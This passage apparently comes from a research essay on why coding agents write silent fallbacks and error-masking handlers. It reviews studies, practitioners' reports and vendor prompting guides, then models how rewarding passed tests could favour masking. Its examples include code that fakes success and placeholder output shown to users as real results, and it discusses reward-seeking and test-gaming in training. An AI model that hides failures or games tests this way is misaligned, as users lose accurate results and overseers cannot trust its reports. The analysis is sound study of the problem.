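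CodeRabbit inferred authorship from signs such as commit messages, so some of the "human" pull requests may contain AI code that showed no such signs. The company also has a commercial interest in the finding that AI code needs more review. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but they depend on what CodeRabbit decided to treat as an issue.

### Agents building on agent code

If agent-written code hides problems, the next agent to work on it should have more trouble. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with an experiment called CodeThread, which has three steps:

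1. The researchers take a real project together with a bug report or feature request, and delete the bodies of some of its functions.
2. An agent rewrites the functions from a description. Its version must pass all the tests that the original code passed, and must not already satisfy the request.
3. The same agent then works on the request twice, once starting from the original human code and once from the agent's version.

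The experiment used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% of requests solved on SWE-Bench Pro. Across roughly 2,500 pairs of runs, the net loss was about 5 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost about 9 points and GPT-5 about 1.

In 454 pairs, only one of the two runs succeeded, and 64% of those successes started from human code. Whether the agent had changed how a function validates input or handles errors helped predict which run would succeed, while standard measures of the agent's code for complexity and verbosity did not. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that the successful run was the one starting from human code were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model labelled these changes,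 and a human check confirmed 48 of 50 of these labels.

Some of the changes are exactly what programmers complain about. Compare:

```python
total = order["total"]
total = order.get("total", 0)
```

If a record has no total field, the first line stops the program and the second supplies 0. Patel and colleagues call the second a silent fallback. In one of their examples, the original C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot` reports a failed operation to its caller. The agent's version prints the error and continues if the error message contains certain words. In another example, a Python function that should reject two lists accepts them and builds a result.

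But the label covers changes in both directions. It would also apply to an agent that added a check and raised a `ValueError` where the human code had none. Two of the paper's five worked examples involve added restrictions. In one, the agent gave a menu option a property that could disable it, so a dialog box never opened and all nine follow-up tests failed. The figure of 1.83 therefore shows that departing from a project's existing rules about input and errors is risky, but not that agents usually do so by being too lenient.

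Human programmers might break the project's unwritten conventions just as often. The follow-up tests belong to a project that grew out of the original code, so any newcomer who rewrote a function from a description would risk breaking one. The experiment had no group of humans doing the same rewriting. The descriptions, which a language model wrote, may also have encouraged lenient code. The sample in the paper includes an instruction to handle one edge case "gracefully by returning a matrix filled with zeros", so an agent that did this was following instructions.

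Patel and colleagues also asked how often a departure caused the later failure. They had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the run that started from human code succeeded. The second round of work left the departure unchanged in 86% of these cases, and the model traced a failing test to the departure in 54 of them (20.6%). The researchers discuss this as a result about input and error handling, but according to the appendix they excluded only rewrites that were equivalent to the original or differed in style, so the 54 cases probably include other kinds of change.

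### When the earlier work is already broken

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow the effects of agents' mistakes for longer. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, taken in order from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once building on its own. The researchers ran five agent programs with each of two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

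Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. When all tests from earlier tasks also had to keep passing, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

This was mostly because agents had failed the earlier tasks. In 68% of the runs on agent history, the code already failed earlier tests before the agent began. In 28% of these runs, the agent had previously produced no valid change. In another 26%, the tests failed because of missing names or mismatched function signatures, and in 38% the code ran but gave wrong results. Only 1.9% of the runs that began with failing tests ended with every test passing.

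The agents never saw the tests, so this result doesn't show that they chose to carry on past failures they knew about. The study does show how a fault spreads when nothing exposes it. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads a set of code changes from text. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, which broke the result. Its next task was to let a related constructor accept text, and the agent copied its own faulty method. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code. Faults became entrenched in internet protocols in a similar way, when programmers copied whatever receivers already accepted.

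Some inherited faults caused explicit errors. In another project, the same agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined a missing name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for two tasks in a row. Later code relied on the shared definition, so 8 of 10 tests then stopped under the agent's version with a Python error naming the undefined variable.

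When the agent's earlier work passed all its tests, building on it brought no measurable disadvantage. Agents completed 57.0% of later tasks with every test passing, compared with 54.3% when they built on the developers' code. However, *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that Pan and colleagues selected these cases instead of repairing a random sample of broken repositories, so the comparison can't show how much a repair would help.

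SWE-Maintain's result also seems to conflict with CodeThread, where agent code passed the existing tests but later agents that inherited it scored about 5 points lower. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because SWE-Maintain's margin of error allows a loss of up to 3.8 points when only solving the new task is counted. SWE-Maintain also used newer models and smaller tasks, with a median of 17 changed lines, while CodeThread's largest losses came on a benchmark of bigger changes spread over several files. Neither study recorded whether the inherited code masked errors in running data, which code can do even when it passes earlier tests.

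### Reverts, rewrites and later fixes

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days. Human changes had a revert rate of 11.5%, compared with 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

Codex's figure is encouraging, but the comparison is rougher than it appears. Kraishan searched for commits that mentioned a revert in their message and touched the file a pull request had changed most. If many people edit that file, such a commit might undo someone else's work. The human pull requests also came only from repositories where agents were active, while at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from other repositories, so some of Codex's advantage may be due to the projects that used it.

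Agents also did well in Kraishan's security study, which searched the added code for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as passwords written into the program. It found at least one in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, an odds ratio of 0.63. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as the others, which made a match more likely. CodeRabbit reported the opposite, with security issues up to 2.74 times as common in AI code, and named password handling as the most prominent problem. The two studies counted different things in different samples. None of Kraishan's eight patterns concerns what a program does with malformed state, so his result is not evidence for or against the complaint about masking.

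Whether agent code lasts as long as human code depends heavily on how one counts:

- Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that 7.33% of the functions and classes agents had added later disappeared, against 4.10% for people. Half of these removals came within 3 days for agents and 34 days for people. Agents did more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly, and the authors think this explains much of the gap.
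- *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared 648,959 lines within the same 215 repositories. With every pull request weighted equally, agent lines were about 17% less likely than human lines to be due for a change at any given time.
- *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) confirmed that people did not modify agent code sooner under any method of counting. The advantage for agents appeared only when each pull request counted once, and only for agents that work under human supervision. Corrections made up 35.6% of the later changes to agent code and 32.5% of those to human code.

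A more direct sign of trouble is a later pull request that repairs an earlier one. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026, *Who Finishes the Job?*) looked for repairs within 30 days of a merge and used a language model, checked against human judgements, to discard unrelated changes. They found such fixes after 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times higher for agents. Of the fixes to agent code, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the code. Codex had the highest rate of these fixes among the five agents, 5.5%, although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study. People may ask Codex to correct a change instead of reverting it.

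All of these measures depend on someone noticing the problem, and this limitation matters more for masking than for most other faults. If a change makes the shop's report crash on order 3, someone will probably fix it the same week, but a change that counts order 3 as 0 may stay for years and look durable in a study of code survival. If agents mask errors more often than people do, counts of reverts and fixes will understate the harm, and long survival may even be a sign of masking.

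Tests could uncover such code sooner, but they seldom run it. In the Java pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues studied, tests missed only 13% of the `if` statements and 16% of the assignments that agents added. They missed 67.5% of the lines that raise exceptions and 86% of the lines in exception-handling blocks, although the 86% is based on only 43 lines. People may leave such lines untested just as often.

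## What programmers report and what AI companies tell their models

Counts of reverts and later fixes include only the faults that somebody noticed. Programmers who read an agent's code line by line can spot a masked error before it does damage, and many have written about what they found. Karpathy's October 2025 remark that models are terrified of exceptions drew almost 6,900 likes. He called exceptions "a normal part of life" and then posted a spoof of an agent's code for dividing a by b. Among other precautions, the function returns infinity whenever a is more than half the largest floating-point number, whatever b is, so dividing 10^308 by 10^300 gives infinity instead of 100 million. One person replied seriously that recent models catch unexpected values and substitute fake ones so that a function can never fail.

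### Substitutes that look like results

The agent in Goedecke's wiki example was Codex, and the algorithm he wanted was the Louvain method, which groups pages that link to each other more than chance would predict. He has also seen Claude Code and GitHub Copilot add fallbacks. If an app's request to a language model fails, the agent's code returns a canned reply. If another company's service leaves out some data, the code may insert placeholders. The agent also backs up a sophisticated spam detector with a plain keyword search.

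Goedecke thinks this does the most harm in prototypes, because people trying out an idea usually judge the output and don't read the code. Suppose a developer compares two ways of grouping pages, and both crash and fall back to alphabetical order. The two methods get identical scores, and the developer concludes that the choice between them doesn't matter.

He finds fallbacks in finished products merely annoying, since a programmer can delete them before submitting the pull request. This works only if the programmer can tell which ones to delete. A developer who has reviewed thousands of agents' changes complains that agents add error handling before anyone knows which errors occur. The reviewer then has to work out whether the failure each branch handles is possible, and in a large pull request the extra branches can make the feature hard to find.

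Programmers also describe database lookups that log a warning and return 0 when the query fails. If the lookup is for a price, a lost connection makes the item free. If the query contains a misspelled table name, every lookup fails and every price is 0.

In another case, a script someone had written with AI spent 30 minutes fetching data from a web service but saved none of it because it lacked permission. The script logged each error, carried on, and exited with a success code.

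### A second path for an invariant that should hold

One programmer asked an agent to maintain a data structure so that the program could avoid a slow loop. The agent did so, but it also kept the slow loop in the code that used the structure, in case it had maintained the structure incorrectly. In the shop, the equivalent would be a running revenue figure that saves adding up every order:

```python
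def revenue(shop):
    if shop.running_revenue is not None:
        return shop.running_revenue
    return sum(order.total for order in shop.orders)
```

Unlike most of the fallbacks above, this one returns a correct answer. It is legitimate by Meyer's laws because it meets the same postcondition as the first path. But if a bug leaves the running figure empty, the fallback hides the bug, and the report becomes slow without anyone learning why. If the bug makes the figure wrong instead, the fallback never runs, so it doesn't help.

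By one account, agents regularly write workarounds for violations of an invariant even when the documentation guarantees that it holds. When an exception that should be impossible occurs, they investigate about half the time (a rough impression rather than a count) and otherwise just catch it. The same account describes these workarounds piling up in several layers of a program until neither people nor agents can work out why it fails.

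Boris the Brave includes needless retries among the redundant checks he sees. He explains that nested retries multiply. If a function tries an operation three times, and the function that calls it also tries three times, an operation that cannot succeed runs nine times before the failure is reported. A third layer would make it 27. At a former workplace of his, such retries meant that people sometimes waited an hour for the system to report that another team's service was down, so the habit is not unique to agents.

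In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) writes that agents try to catch every exception they can, log it, and "do a pretty poor recovery". He has some sympathy, because it is hard to tell from code which errors can occur. For example, a call to `fetch_orders()` doesn't show that it may time out, and an agent often sees only a few of a project's files. He suspects that agents would work better in languages where functions return errors as ordinary typed values, though such functions are harder to combine.

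### DAPLab's applications

DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, collected failures more systematically. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit), in tests that ran up to November 2025. They used vibe coding, describing each change in words and judging the result without reading the code. They recorded every failure, from small display faults to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they found into nine patterns.

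Error handling is one of the three patterns they single out. They found that agents "prioritize runnable code over correctness" and repeatedly suppress errors that users ought to see. In a journal app, a user clicks a button to get an AI summary of the day's entry, and the request fails. The agent's code catches the error and writes it to the browser's developer console, a panel few users open, while the page keeps showing "Generating…".

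The same app provides a worse example, which DAPLab files under a different pattern, failures in connecting to outside services. The agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for the real access key, so the request could never succeed. The app instead showed the user a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". The user could mistake this for a real summary, whereas a screen stuck on "Generating…" at least shows that something is wrong.

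In other patterns, the agent creates the malformed state. DAPLab imagines a shop that takes 10% off any cart worth more than $40. An agent might instead discount only the individual items that cost more than $40. A customer buying items at $30 and $50 would then pay $75 instead of $72. The program raises no exception, so better error handling wouldn't help, and only a check on the total would catch the mistake.

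DAPLab chose patterns that were both frequent and damaging, but it doesn't publish a count for each, and no human programmers built the same apps for comparison. Two of the five tools, Claude and Cline, ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the tools are less independent than they look. DAPLab also overstates the contrast between visible traditional bugs and silent vibe-coding bugs. The square-root function that Meyer found in a textbook hid its failure decades ago, and one of DAPLab's own examples is a calendar that displays every day in a single column, which anyone would notice.

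### When programmers want the extra handling

Some programmers welcome code that keeps running after an error. Someone rescuing files from a failing hard drive wants as many as possible, so one unreadable photo shouldn't stop the job. Others argue that human programmers write too few exception handlers, because an unlikely error in one part of a program often shouldn't interrupt the rest. In software for aircraft or medical devices, a function may have to handle any input.

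The hard drive is a good argument for catching errors, but not for hiding them. A rescue program can do both jobs:

```python
failed = []
for file in files:
    try:
        copy(file)
    except OSError as error:
        failed.append((file, error))
if failed:
    raise SystemExit(f"{len(failed)} files not copied: {failed}")
```

`OSError` covers only trouble with disks and files, so other errors still stop the program. Otherwise, it copies everything it can, lists what it missed, and exits with a failure code. If the data-loading script had ended this way, its owner would have known that it had saved nothing.

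### Cases without a denominator

The detailed reports describe much the same habits in tools from several companies. They are good evidence that agents have these habits, but they don't reliably show how often the habits occur. Suppose a programmer finds 20 handlers in a month that hide bugs. That is alarming if the agent wrote 25 handlers but modest if it wrote 2,000, and a colleague who wrote 2,000 by hand might have hidden 20 bugs too. Almost nobody reports the total number of handlers or a comparable figure for handwritten code. The likes on Karpathy's post don't provide these figures either, and people who had no trouble with exceptions had little reason to respond to it.

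Programmers are also more likely to notice a pointless handler than a missing check. A reviewer can see the handler in the code, but when an agent ignores malformed state, it writes no check to complain about. Practitioners' reports therefore probably exaggerate how common masking is relative to ignoring. They may also miss the handlers that hide errors best.

Personal impressions of agents are also unreliable because the same agent can perform very differently on the same task from one run to the next. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a 2026 essay, reports results for "caveman mode", a popular add-on that makes agents write in clipped phrases to save money. After two runs of one task, the average cost was $12.45 with the add-on and $40.38 without it, a saving of 69%. The saving shrank to 26% after 50 runs, which is far more than most people do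 before recommending a tool or complaining about one.

Repeated reports of one specific habit are stronger evidence than a comparison of costs, because a single silent fallback proves that agents write them. Showing that one model writes them more often than another, or that the problem has improved since the spring, takes many runs of each. Benchmarks don't always settle such disputes. The essay's author and a few acquaintances found that Claude Opus 4.8 made up bad explanations more often than GPT-5.5 during real debugging, although two benchmarks on false information scored Opus much better. The benchmarks may have measured something else.

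### The instructions that companies recommend

AI companies can observe far more of their models' work than any one programmer can. Their prompting guides include sample text for developers to add to a model's instructions. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a sample meant to prevent over-engineering includes the line "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen". It also includes instructions to trust internal code and to validate only at the system's boundaries, such as user input and outside services. Khlebnikov and Lakos similarly distinguish between internal and external assumptions.

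The sample shows that Anthropic thought the behaviour worth correcting, at least for some customers. It does not show how often the behaviour occurs, and Anthropic offers the text only to developers who see the problem in their own work. Anthropic also seems to regard the extra handling more as clutter than as concealment. In describing the underlying tendency in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic mentions extra files, unnecessary abstractions and unrequested flexibility, but it mentions error handling only in the suggested remedy.

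In the shop's code, a model that followed this instruction might leave out the three checks in `order_total`, which would be an improvement. But it might also leave out the comparison between each total and its lines, since a mismatch there also "can't happen". The sample discourages needless checks but doesn't require an error when a supposedly impossible state occurs. Programmers who write their own instructions often do tell the agent to fail early and visibly, to pass errors up to the caller and never to invent a default value.

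Another sample in the same guide comes closer. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes focuses too much on making tests pass, and suggests asking the model to tell the user if a task is infeasible instead of working around it. That instruction would have suited the program with the missing `index_value` column, although Twiss's ban on commentary would have made it harder to follow.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, written for a model released in June 2026, repeats the line about error handling almost word for word. It recommends the line for higher effort settings, at which the model deliberates longer and may tidy up code nobody asked it to touch. Anthropic gives no test result for this instruction, but it says that in tests another instruction in the guide nearly eliminated invented progress reports.

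Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* omits the line. It says that Opus 5 completes tasks "rather than leaving stubs or placeholders", and warns instead that the model may widen a task or check its own work too much. The omission is weak evidence that the newer model has lost the habit, because Anthropic has been cutting instructions generally. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Its example is a rule about code comments, which Anthropic replaced with advice to match the surrounding code. If those evaluations supply only well-formed data, as the usual benchmarks do, they would not detect an increase or decrease in masking.

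OpenAI's recent guides contain no comparable instruction. The coding advice in *Using GPT-6.2* covers reusing existing code, keeping code readable and avoiding needless helper functions, but not exception handlers or default values. *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention them either, and its coding advice is mainly about avoiding excessive testing. OpenAI presents the sample instructions in these guides as responses to behaviour it has observed, so it may have seen little needless error handling in these models, or heard more complaints about other things. Goedecke saw fallbacks in Codex, but with earlier models.

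One piece of OpenAI's advice could even lead an agent to keep code that hides malformed data. The sample for GPT-6.2 includes an instruction to "preserve the behavior its callers rely on" when removing or merging code, unless the task requires a change. This is normally sensible, but in the shop example the warehouse program relies on `order_total` returning 0 for damaged orders, so an agent tidying up that function would have a reason to keep the 0.

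## How rewarding passed tests could favour masking, and the rival explanations

AI companies tell developers how to curb needless error handling, but not where it comes from. Programmers have offered guesses, and Goedecke's is typical: code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed, so models in training learn to write fallbacks. For this to be right, six things have to be true:

1. During training, the model's code sometimes meets a condition that it doesn't provide for.
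2. Code that lets the resulting exception through fails the test.
3. Code that masks the exception sometimes passes.
4. Tests seldom require an exception in these situations.
5. The model already masks errors in some of its attempts, because training can only reinforce what the model sometimes does.
6. The habit carries over from training tasks to users' projects.

An agent certainly loses reward for a crash under an all-or-nothing rule like the one in *Rufus-Air*. *SWE-Master* (2026), a published recipe for training a coding agent, uses the same rule and counts both the tests that failed before the agent's change and those that already passed. The minimal reward function in a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also uses this rule, and it gives no reward to a run longer than three seconds.

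Code that masks a missing value can pass a test that doesn't check that value. Suppose the shop wants a page that lists each order with the customer's name and the total. Someone writes a test that checks only the names and, to save typing, leaves the totals out of the test data. Code that reads `order["total"]` crashes, but code that reads `order.get("total", 0)` prints the right names beside a total of 0 and passes. The same thing happens if a bug in the agent's own code causes the totals to be missing.

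### The arithmetic

Suppose a task has n independent tests. Each one trips an unexpected condition with probability p, and when that happens, a masked result still passes with probability q. Direct code, which lets the exception through, passes every test with probability

(1 − p)^n

Masking code fails a test only if the condition arises and the masked result is also wrong for that test, so it passes every test with probability

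(1 − p(1 − q))^n

With p = 0.05, q = 0.3 and n = 20, direct code passes about 36% of the time and masking code about 49%. The values are illustrative because nobody has published measurements of p and q for a real training run.

The advantage of masking depends heavily on these assumptions. If the unexpected condition arises in only 1% of tests, the chance of passing all 20 is 82% without masking and 87% with it. If the condition arises in 5% of tests but the reward is the fraction passed, as in part of Mehta and colleagues' training, the expected rewards are 95% and 96.5%, however many tests there are. If one bug affects all 20 tests together, rather than each independently, masking gains almost nothing because all 20 masked results would have to pass.

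Even a modest advantage can make masking common over repeated rounds of training. A model might start out masking errors in 5% of its attempts, then train in each round by imitating only the attempts that passed. With the first set of numbers, each round multiplies the odds of masking by 1.37, so after ten rounds the model masks in about 55% of its attempts. Real training is less simple, and the model also gets better at the tasks, which lowers p and shrinks the advantage.

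The formulas leave out the best response, which is to find out why the total is missing and fix the cause. A correct fix passes the tests, whatever they check. Masking is advantageous mainly when the agent cannot see the tests or has too few steps left to trace the cause.

Many of the handlers that programmers complain about guard against events that almost never happen. Such a handler doesn't affect the reward in training. But because the reward applies to the whole attempt, training may reinforce these handlers along with useful ones. This would explain why coding agents write handlers even for what Karpathy called "any infinitesimally likely case".

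### Tests that require an error

The advantage reverses if enough tests require an exception. In pytest, a common testing tool for Python, such a test looks like this:

```python
def test_damaged_order():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        revenue([{"id": 3, "lines": [150, 250], "total": None}])
```

The test passes only if `revenue` raises a `ValueError`. Returning 0 or accidentally raising a `TypeError` by adding `None` to a number fails. Let s be the probability that a test requires an error when the unexpected condition arises. Code that raises the required error passes every test with probability (1 − p(1 − s))^n. This is higher than the probability for masking whenever s is greater than q, for any p above zero and any n. If s is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, code that raises the error passes about 60% of the time, against 49% for masking. Karpathy's joke petition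 for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions" amounts to a request for a higher s.

In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) measured how often tests provoke exceptions by running the test suites of 25 Python systems. They recorded every exception, including those the code handled before they reached the test. Of the 5,372 functions that the tests ran, 21.4% raised at least one exception. In the median function among these, one call in ten raised an exception. One function in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was called about 1.28 million times and raised an exception only once, because of a malformed message.

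But exceptions can be rare in a test suite while s is high. Python's `monthrange` function, which gives the number of days in a month, rejects any month outside 1 to 12. The tests called it 221 times, and only three calls supplied an invalid month. Three tests in the suite require the error, so every invalid month seems to have been there to check the rejection.

Whether masking is rewarded depends on why the unexpected condition arises. When programmers put bad data into a test on purpose, they usually want to check the response, and the correct response is often an error. When the agent's own bug loses a total, or a test's author leaves out a field that seemed irrelevant, the test expects a normal result, so raising an exception fails it. The value of s is therefore roughly the share of unexpected conditions that somebody planned. A weak model writes many bugs, so most of the conditions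 it meets are accidents and masking is rewarded. As the model improves, accidents become rarer, s rises, and the pressure towards masking should ease or even reverse.

Existing tests also protect existing checks that reject invalid input. An agent that rewrote `monthrange` to return a default for month 13 would fail three tests and lose its reward. A new function has no such protection unless the task's tests check that it rejects invalid input. If rewarding passed tests does cause masking, agents should mask more in code they add than in checks that already exist.

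Public descriptions of training don't establish how large s is, because s depends on what the tests contain. Together AI, for example, trained DeepSWE-Preview on 4,500 tasks from real software projects, using reinforcement learning alone. Descriptions like this give the number of tasks and the rule for the reward, but not the contents of the tests. Pull requests are a poor substitute for training tasks because their tests often miss the changed code entirely. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests seldom run the lines that raise exceptions in agents' Python changes, but also that in 64.8% of the Python pull requests the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Training tests must run some of the new code, because developers choose tasks where at least one test fails before the fix and passes afterwards.

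Some evidence suggests that researchers have paid more attention to preventing exceptions than to requiring them. According to *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, earlier work on using language models to write exception-related code mostly involved finding places where an exception might go unhandled and adding a handler. Writing code that raises exceptions requires knowing when the developers want one, which tests like `test_damaged_order` can specify.

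Strictness can also reduce reward in a way that the formulas don't capture. Early in *SWE-Master*'s training, the agent sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests until the run ended without a submission. About 24.3% of these attempts had already solved the task. *SWE-Master* partly blames "excessively rigorous" self-imposed tests, and its developers changed the training to submit the code anyway. Under the original rule, an agent that doubted its own work earned less than one that didn't, although this affected when a run ended rather than how the code handled bad data.

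### Human code swallows exceptions too

Language models may simply have learned masking from people. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning most or all users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly.

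A quarter of the catastrophic failures happened because a handler ignored the error or only logged it. In one case, the database HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large. It removed the record of the old section, but the split failed before the new sections existed. The handler logged "split failed" and carried on, and the data was lost. The developers fixed it by making the handler retry the split.

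In all but one of the catastrophic cases with faulty handling, the developers of these systems had written code that detected the error but responded to it badly. Programmers now make much the same complaint about agents. In another 8% of the catastrophic failures, the developers made the opposite mistake, writing a handler that caught too many kinds of exception and shut the whole system down over a minor one. Human code therefore gives models examples of excessive rejection as well as masking.

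The 92% is a share of disasters, not of handlers, and Yuan and colleagues point out that their method missed all the errors that programmers had handled correctly. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (de Pádua and Shang, 2017) counted the handlers in 16 Java and C# projects. About 12% of the nearly 11,800 handlers were empty, with the share ranging from 3% to 31% by project. Others only logged the error or returned null, the equivalent of Python's `None`. A model that imitated this code faithfully would regularly mask errors even without being rewarded for it.

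Imitation is also the simplest explanation for why agents ignore malformed state. Python programmers seldom check a function's inputs, so a model trained on their code will seldom do it either. Rewarding passed tests does little to change this, since a check that no test exercises earns no reward.

AIRA's comparison suggests that agents mask more than people do, which imitation does not easily explain. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) reports a much larger gap in error handling, but the gap nearly disappears when adjusted for the length of the code. It gave nine models security-related programming tasks and compared their code with human answers from Stack Overflow. Some form of error handling appeared in 31% of the models' samples and 8% of the human ones. The models wrote about 50 lines per answer and the humans about 14, because people on Stack Overflow post fragments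 for others to fit into a program. The comparison also does not distinguish handlers that hide an error from handlers that report one.

Differences between models are harder to attribute to the human code they were trained on. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) had three models write scripts for construction safety from the same prompts. GPT-4o-Mini included error handling in 3.3% of its scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%. All three companies presumably started from much the same public code, so the difference probably came from how they selected it or from later training, though the result doesn't show which.

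### People who dislike crashes

Parris attributes masking to human raters, an explanation he calls the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Suppose two models each write the shop's revenue report, and a rater runs both programs. One stops with an error about order 3, and the other prints 350. Adding up the orders by hand would show that 350 is wrong, but a rater with five minutes per comparison may well choose the program that produced an answer. Many such choices would teach a model to avoid visible failure.

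Twiss offers a similar explanation based on feedback from users instead of hired raters. Companies can treat a user's acceptance of a suggestion as a sign that it was good. Experienced programmers might reject a plausible but useless fix, but as more beginners use these tools, more of the people giving feedback accept whatever runs. The contrast between GPT-5 and GPT-4 in Twiss's missing-column test fits this explanation and the test-reward explanation equally well, because newer models have had more of both kinds of training.

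Parris's hypothesis partly overlaps with the argument about tests, because he also mentions code that earns credit by running to completion or by meeting "a shallow success criterion", which would describe many automated tests. But a rater can read the code, whereas a test only runs it. A rater may mark code down for clutter, or may like the look of careful error handling that never runs. If raters are responsible, masking should be worst where a person sees the output at once, as in a short script or a web page, and milder in code deep inside a server. Parris says direct proof would require giving the same programming tasks to a base model, which has learned only to imitate text, and to a version trained on human feedback. His audit did not do this.

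### An agent that sees only part of the program

An agent that has opened only the file containing the report hasn't seen that the constructor rejects orders with a wrong total, which a programmer who has worked on the shop's code for years would know. Based on that file alone, a total could be missing, so it is reasonable to check. A new human colleague who had read only that file might add the same check, so a quirk of training isn't needed to explain it.

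*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on series of requests for the same program, where a later request can depend on an assumption from an earlier one. In one series, the agent working on request 9 had no record of request 8 and broke something that request 8 had established. A grader that ran only the new test for request 9 would have accepted the code. Across ten models, 59% of the failures that the full set of tests caught came after the tests the agent chose to run had all passed. Ignorance does not explain every failure, though, because in at least 43 of 300 examined, the agent's own test output had already included the name of a test that later failed in grading.

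An agent's partial view of a program explains needless checks better than it explains masking. If the agent can't see whether a total can be missing, it could write a check that raises an exception as easily as one that returns 0. The explanation for the 0 must also assume that the agent can't see how callers handle exceptions, and returns 0 to avoid breaking code elsewhere. That may be true in a large program, but it doesn't apply to a 20-line script that the agent wrote itself, so masking in small programs is evidence against this explanation.

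### Requests for robust code

Agents may also be doing what someone asked. Users often want "robust" or "production-ready" code that handles errors "gracefully", which can reasonably be read as a request to keep the program running. One of the task descriptions in Patel and colleagues' CodeThread experiment specified a matrix of zeros for an edge case. Goedecke considers whether the company behind an agent might have put a preference for fallbacks in the agent's standing instructions, which users cannot see. He thinks this is less likely than a side effect of training, and that it would be a big mistake if true.

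Instructions clearly explain some cases, but not GPT-5's row numbers, since Twiss asked only for a fix to the error. This explanation also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's published advice, which includes wording developers can use to discourage unnecessary error handling. A company that had deliberately asked for fallbacks would have little reason to offer that wording.

### What each explanation predicts

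The explanations can all be partly true. Models probably learned to mask errors from human code, since test rewards could not reinforce masking in a model that never did it. It is still unclear how much each later influence adds, but the explanations lead to different predictions. In the table, "checkpoints" are copies of a model that developers save during training, and "more context" means showing the agent where the program enforces an invariant.

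| Explanation | Base model | Successive checkpoints | More context | Training tests that require errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for passed tests | Masks about as often as the code it learned from | Masking rises during training on ordinary tests | Little change | Masking falls |
| Human code | Masks about as often as the finished model | No steady trend | Model copies the style of the surrounding code | Masking falls if the reward is strong enough |
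| Raters and users | Masks less than the finished model | Masking rises during training on people's judgements | Little change | Masking falls, but may return if raters' judgements come later |
| Partial view of the program | Masks where it cannot see the rule | No steady trend | Masking falls sharply | Masking falls only for rules that the tests reveal |
| Requests for robust code | Masks when the text before it calls for robustness | Masking rises as the model follows instructions better | Little change unless the instructions change | Little change while prompts stay the same |

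Successive checkpoints offer the clearest comparison if developers keep the stages of training separate. If masking increased during training on tests, that would count against human code, raters and a partial view as complete explanations. It would not show whether the model had learned a habit or was working out what the grader would reward. The latter is plausible because Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that later checkpoints of one OpenAI model increasingly did what they believed a grader rewarded.

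If changing the tests reduces masking, that is only weak evidence that the original tests caused it, because a strong enough reward for raising exceptions can suppress masking whatever its cause. The evidence would be stronger if, starting from the same model, training with ordinary tests increased masking and training with tests that require errors reduced it.

Base models are awkward to test because they continue a text instead of answering a request. If the text is a file full of handlers that return 0, the model will probably write another such handler. Agents also now contribute to a large share of public projects, so a recent base model that has only imitated public code may still have learned to mask errors from code that earlier agents wrote.

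The nearest published comparison covers redundant code in general, not error handling in particular. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions, mainly by imitating good answers. Extra or redundant code accounted for 10% of the base DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's failures at filling in a missing piece of code, and 58% of the tuned version's. Later training can evidently make a model add unnecessary code, and this may not require test rewards. However, the percentages describe only failed attempts.

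Together AI's DeepSWE-Preview would allow a more direct test. The company trained it from an existing model, Qwen3-32B, using only reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Comparing the two models on the shop's three orders and a few hundred similar problems could show whether that training had made masking more common. It would not explain any masking by Qwen3-32B itself, which had already been through other kinds of training.

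## Experiments on training itself

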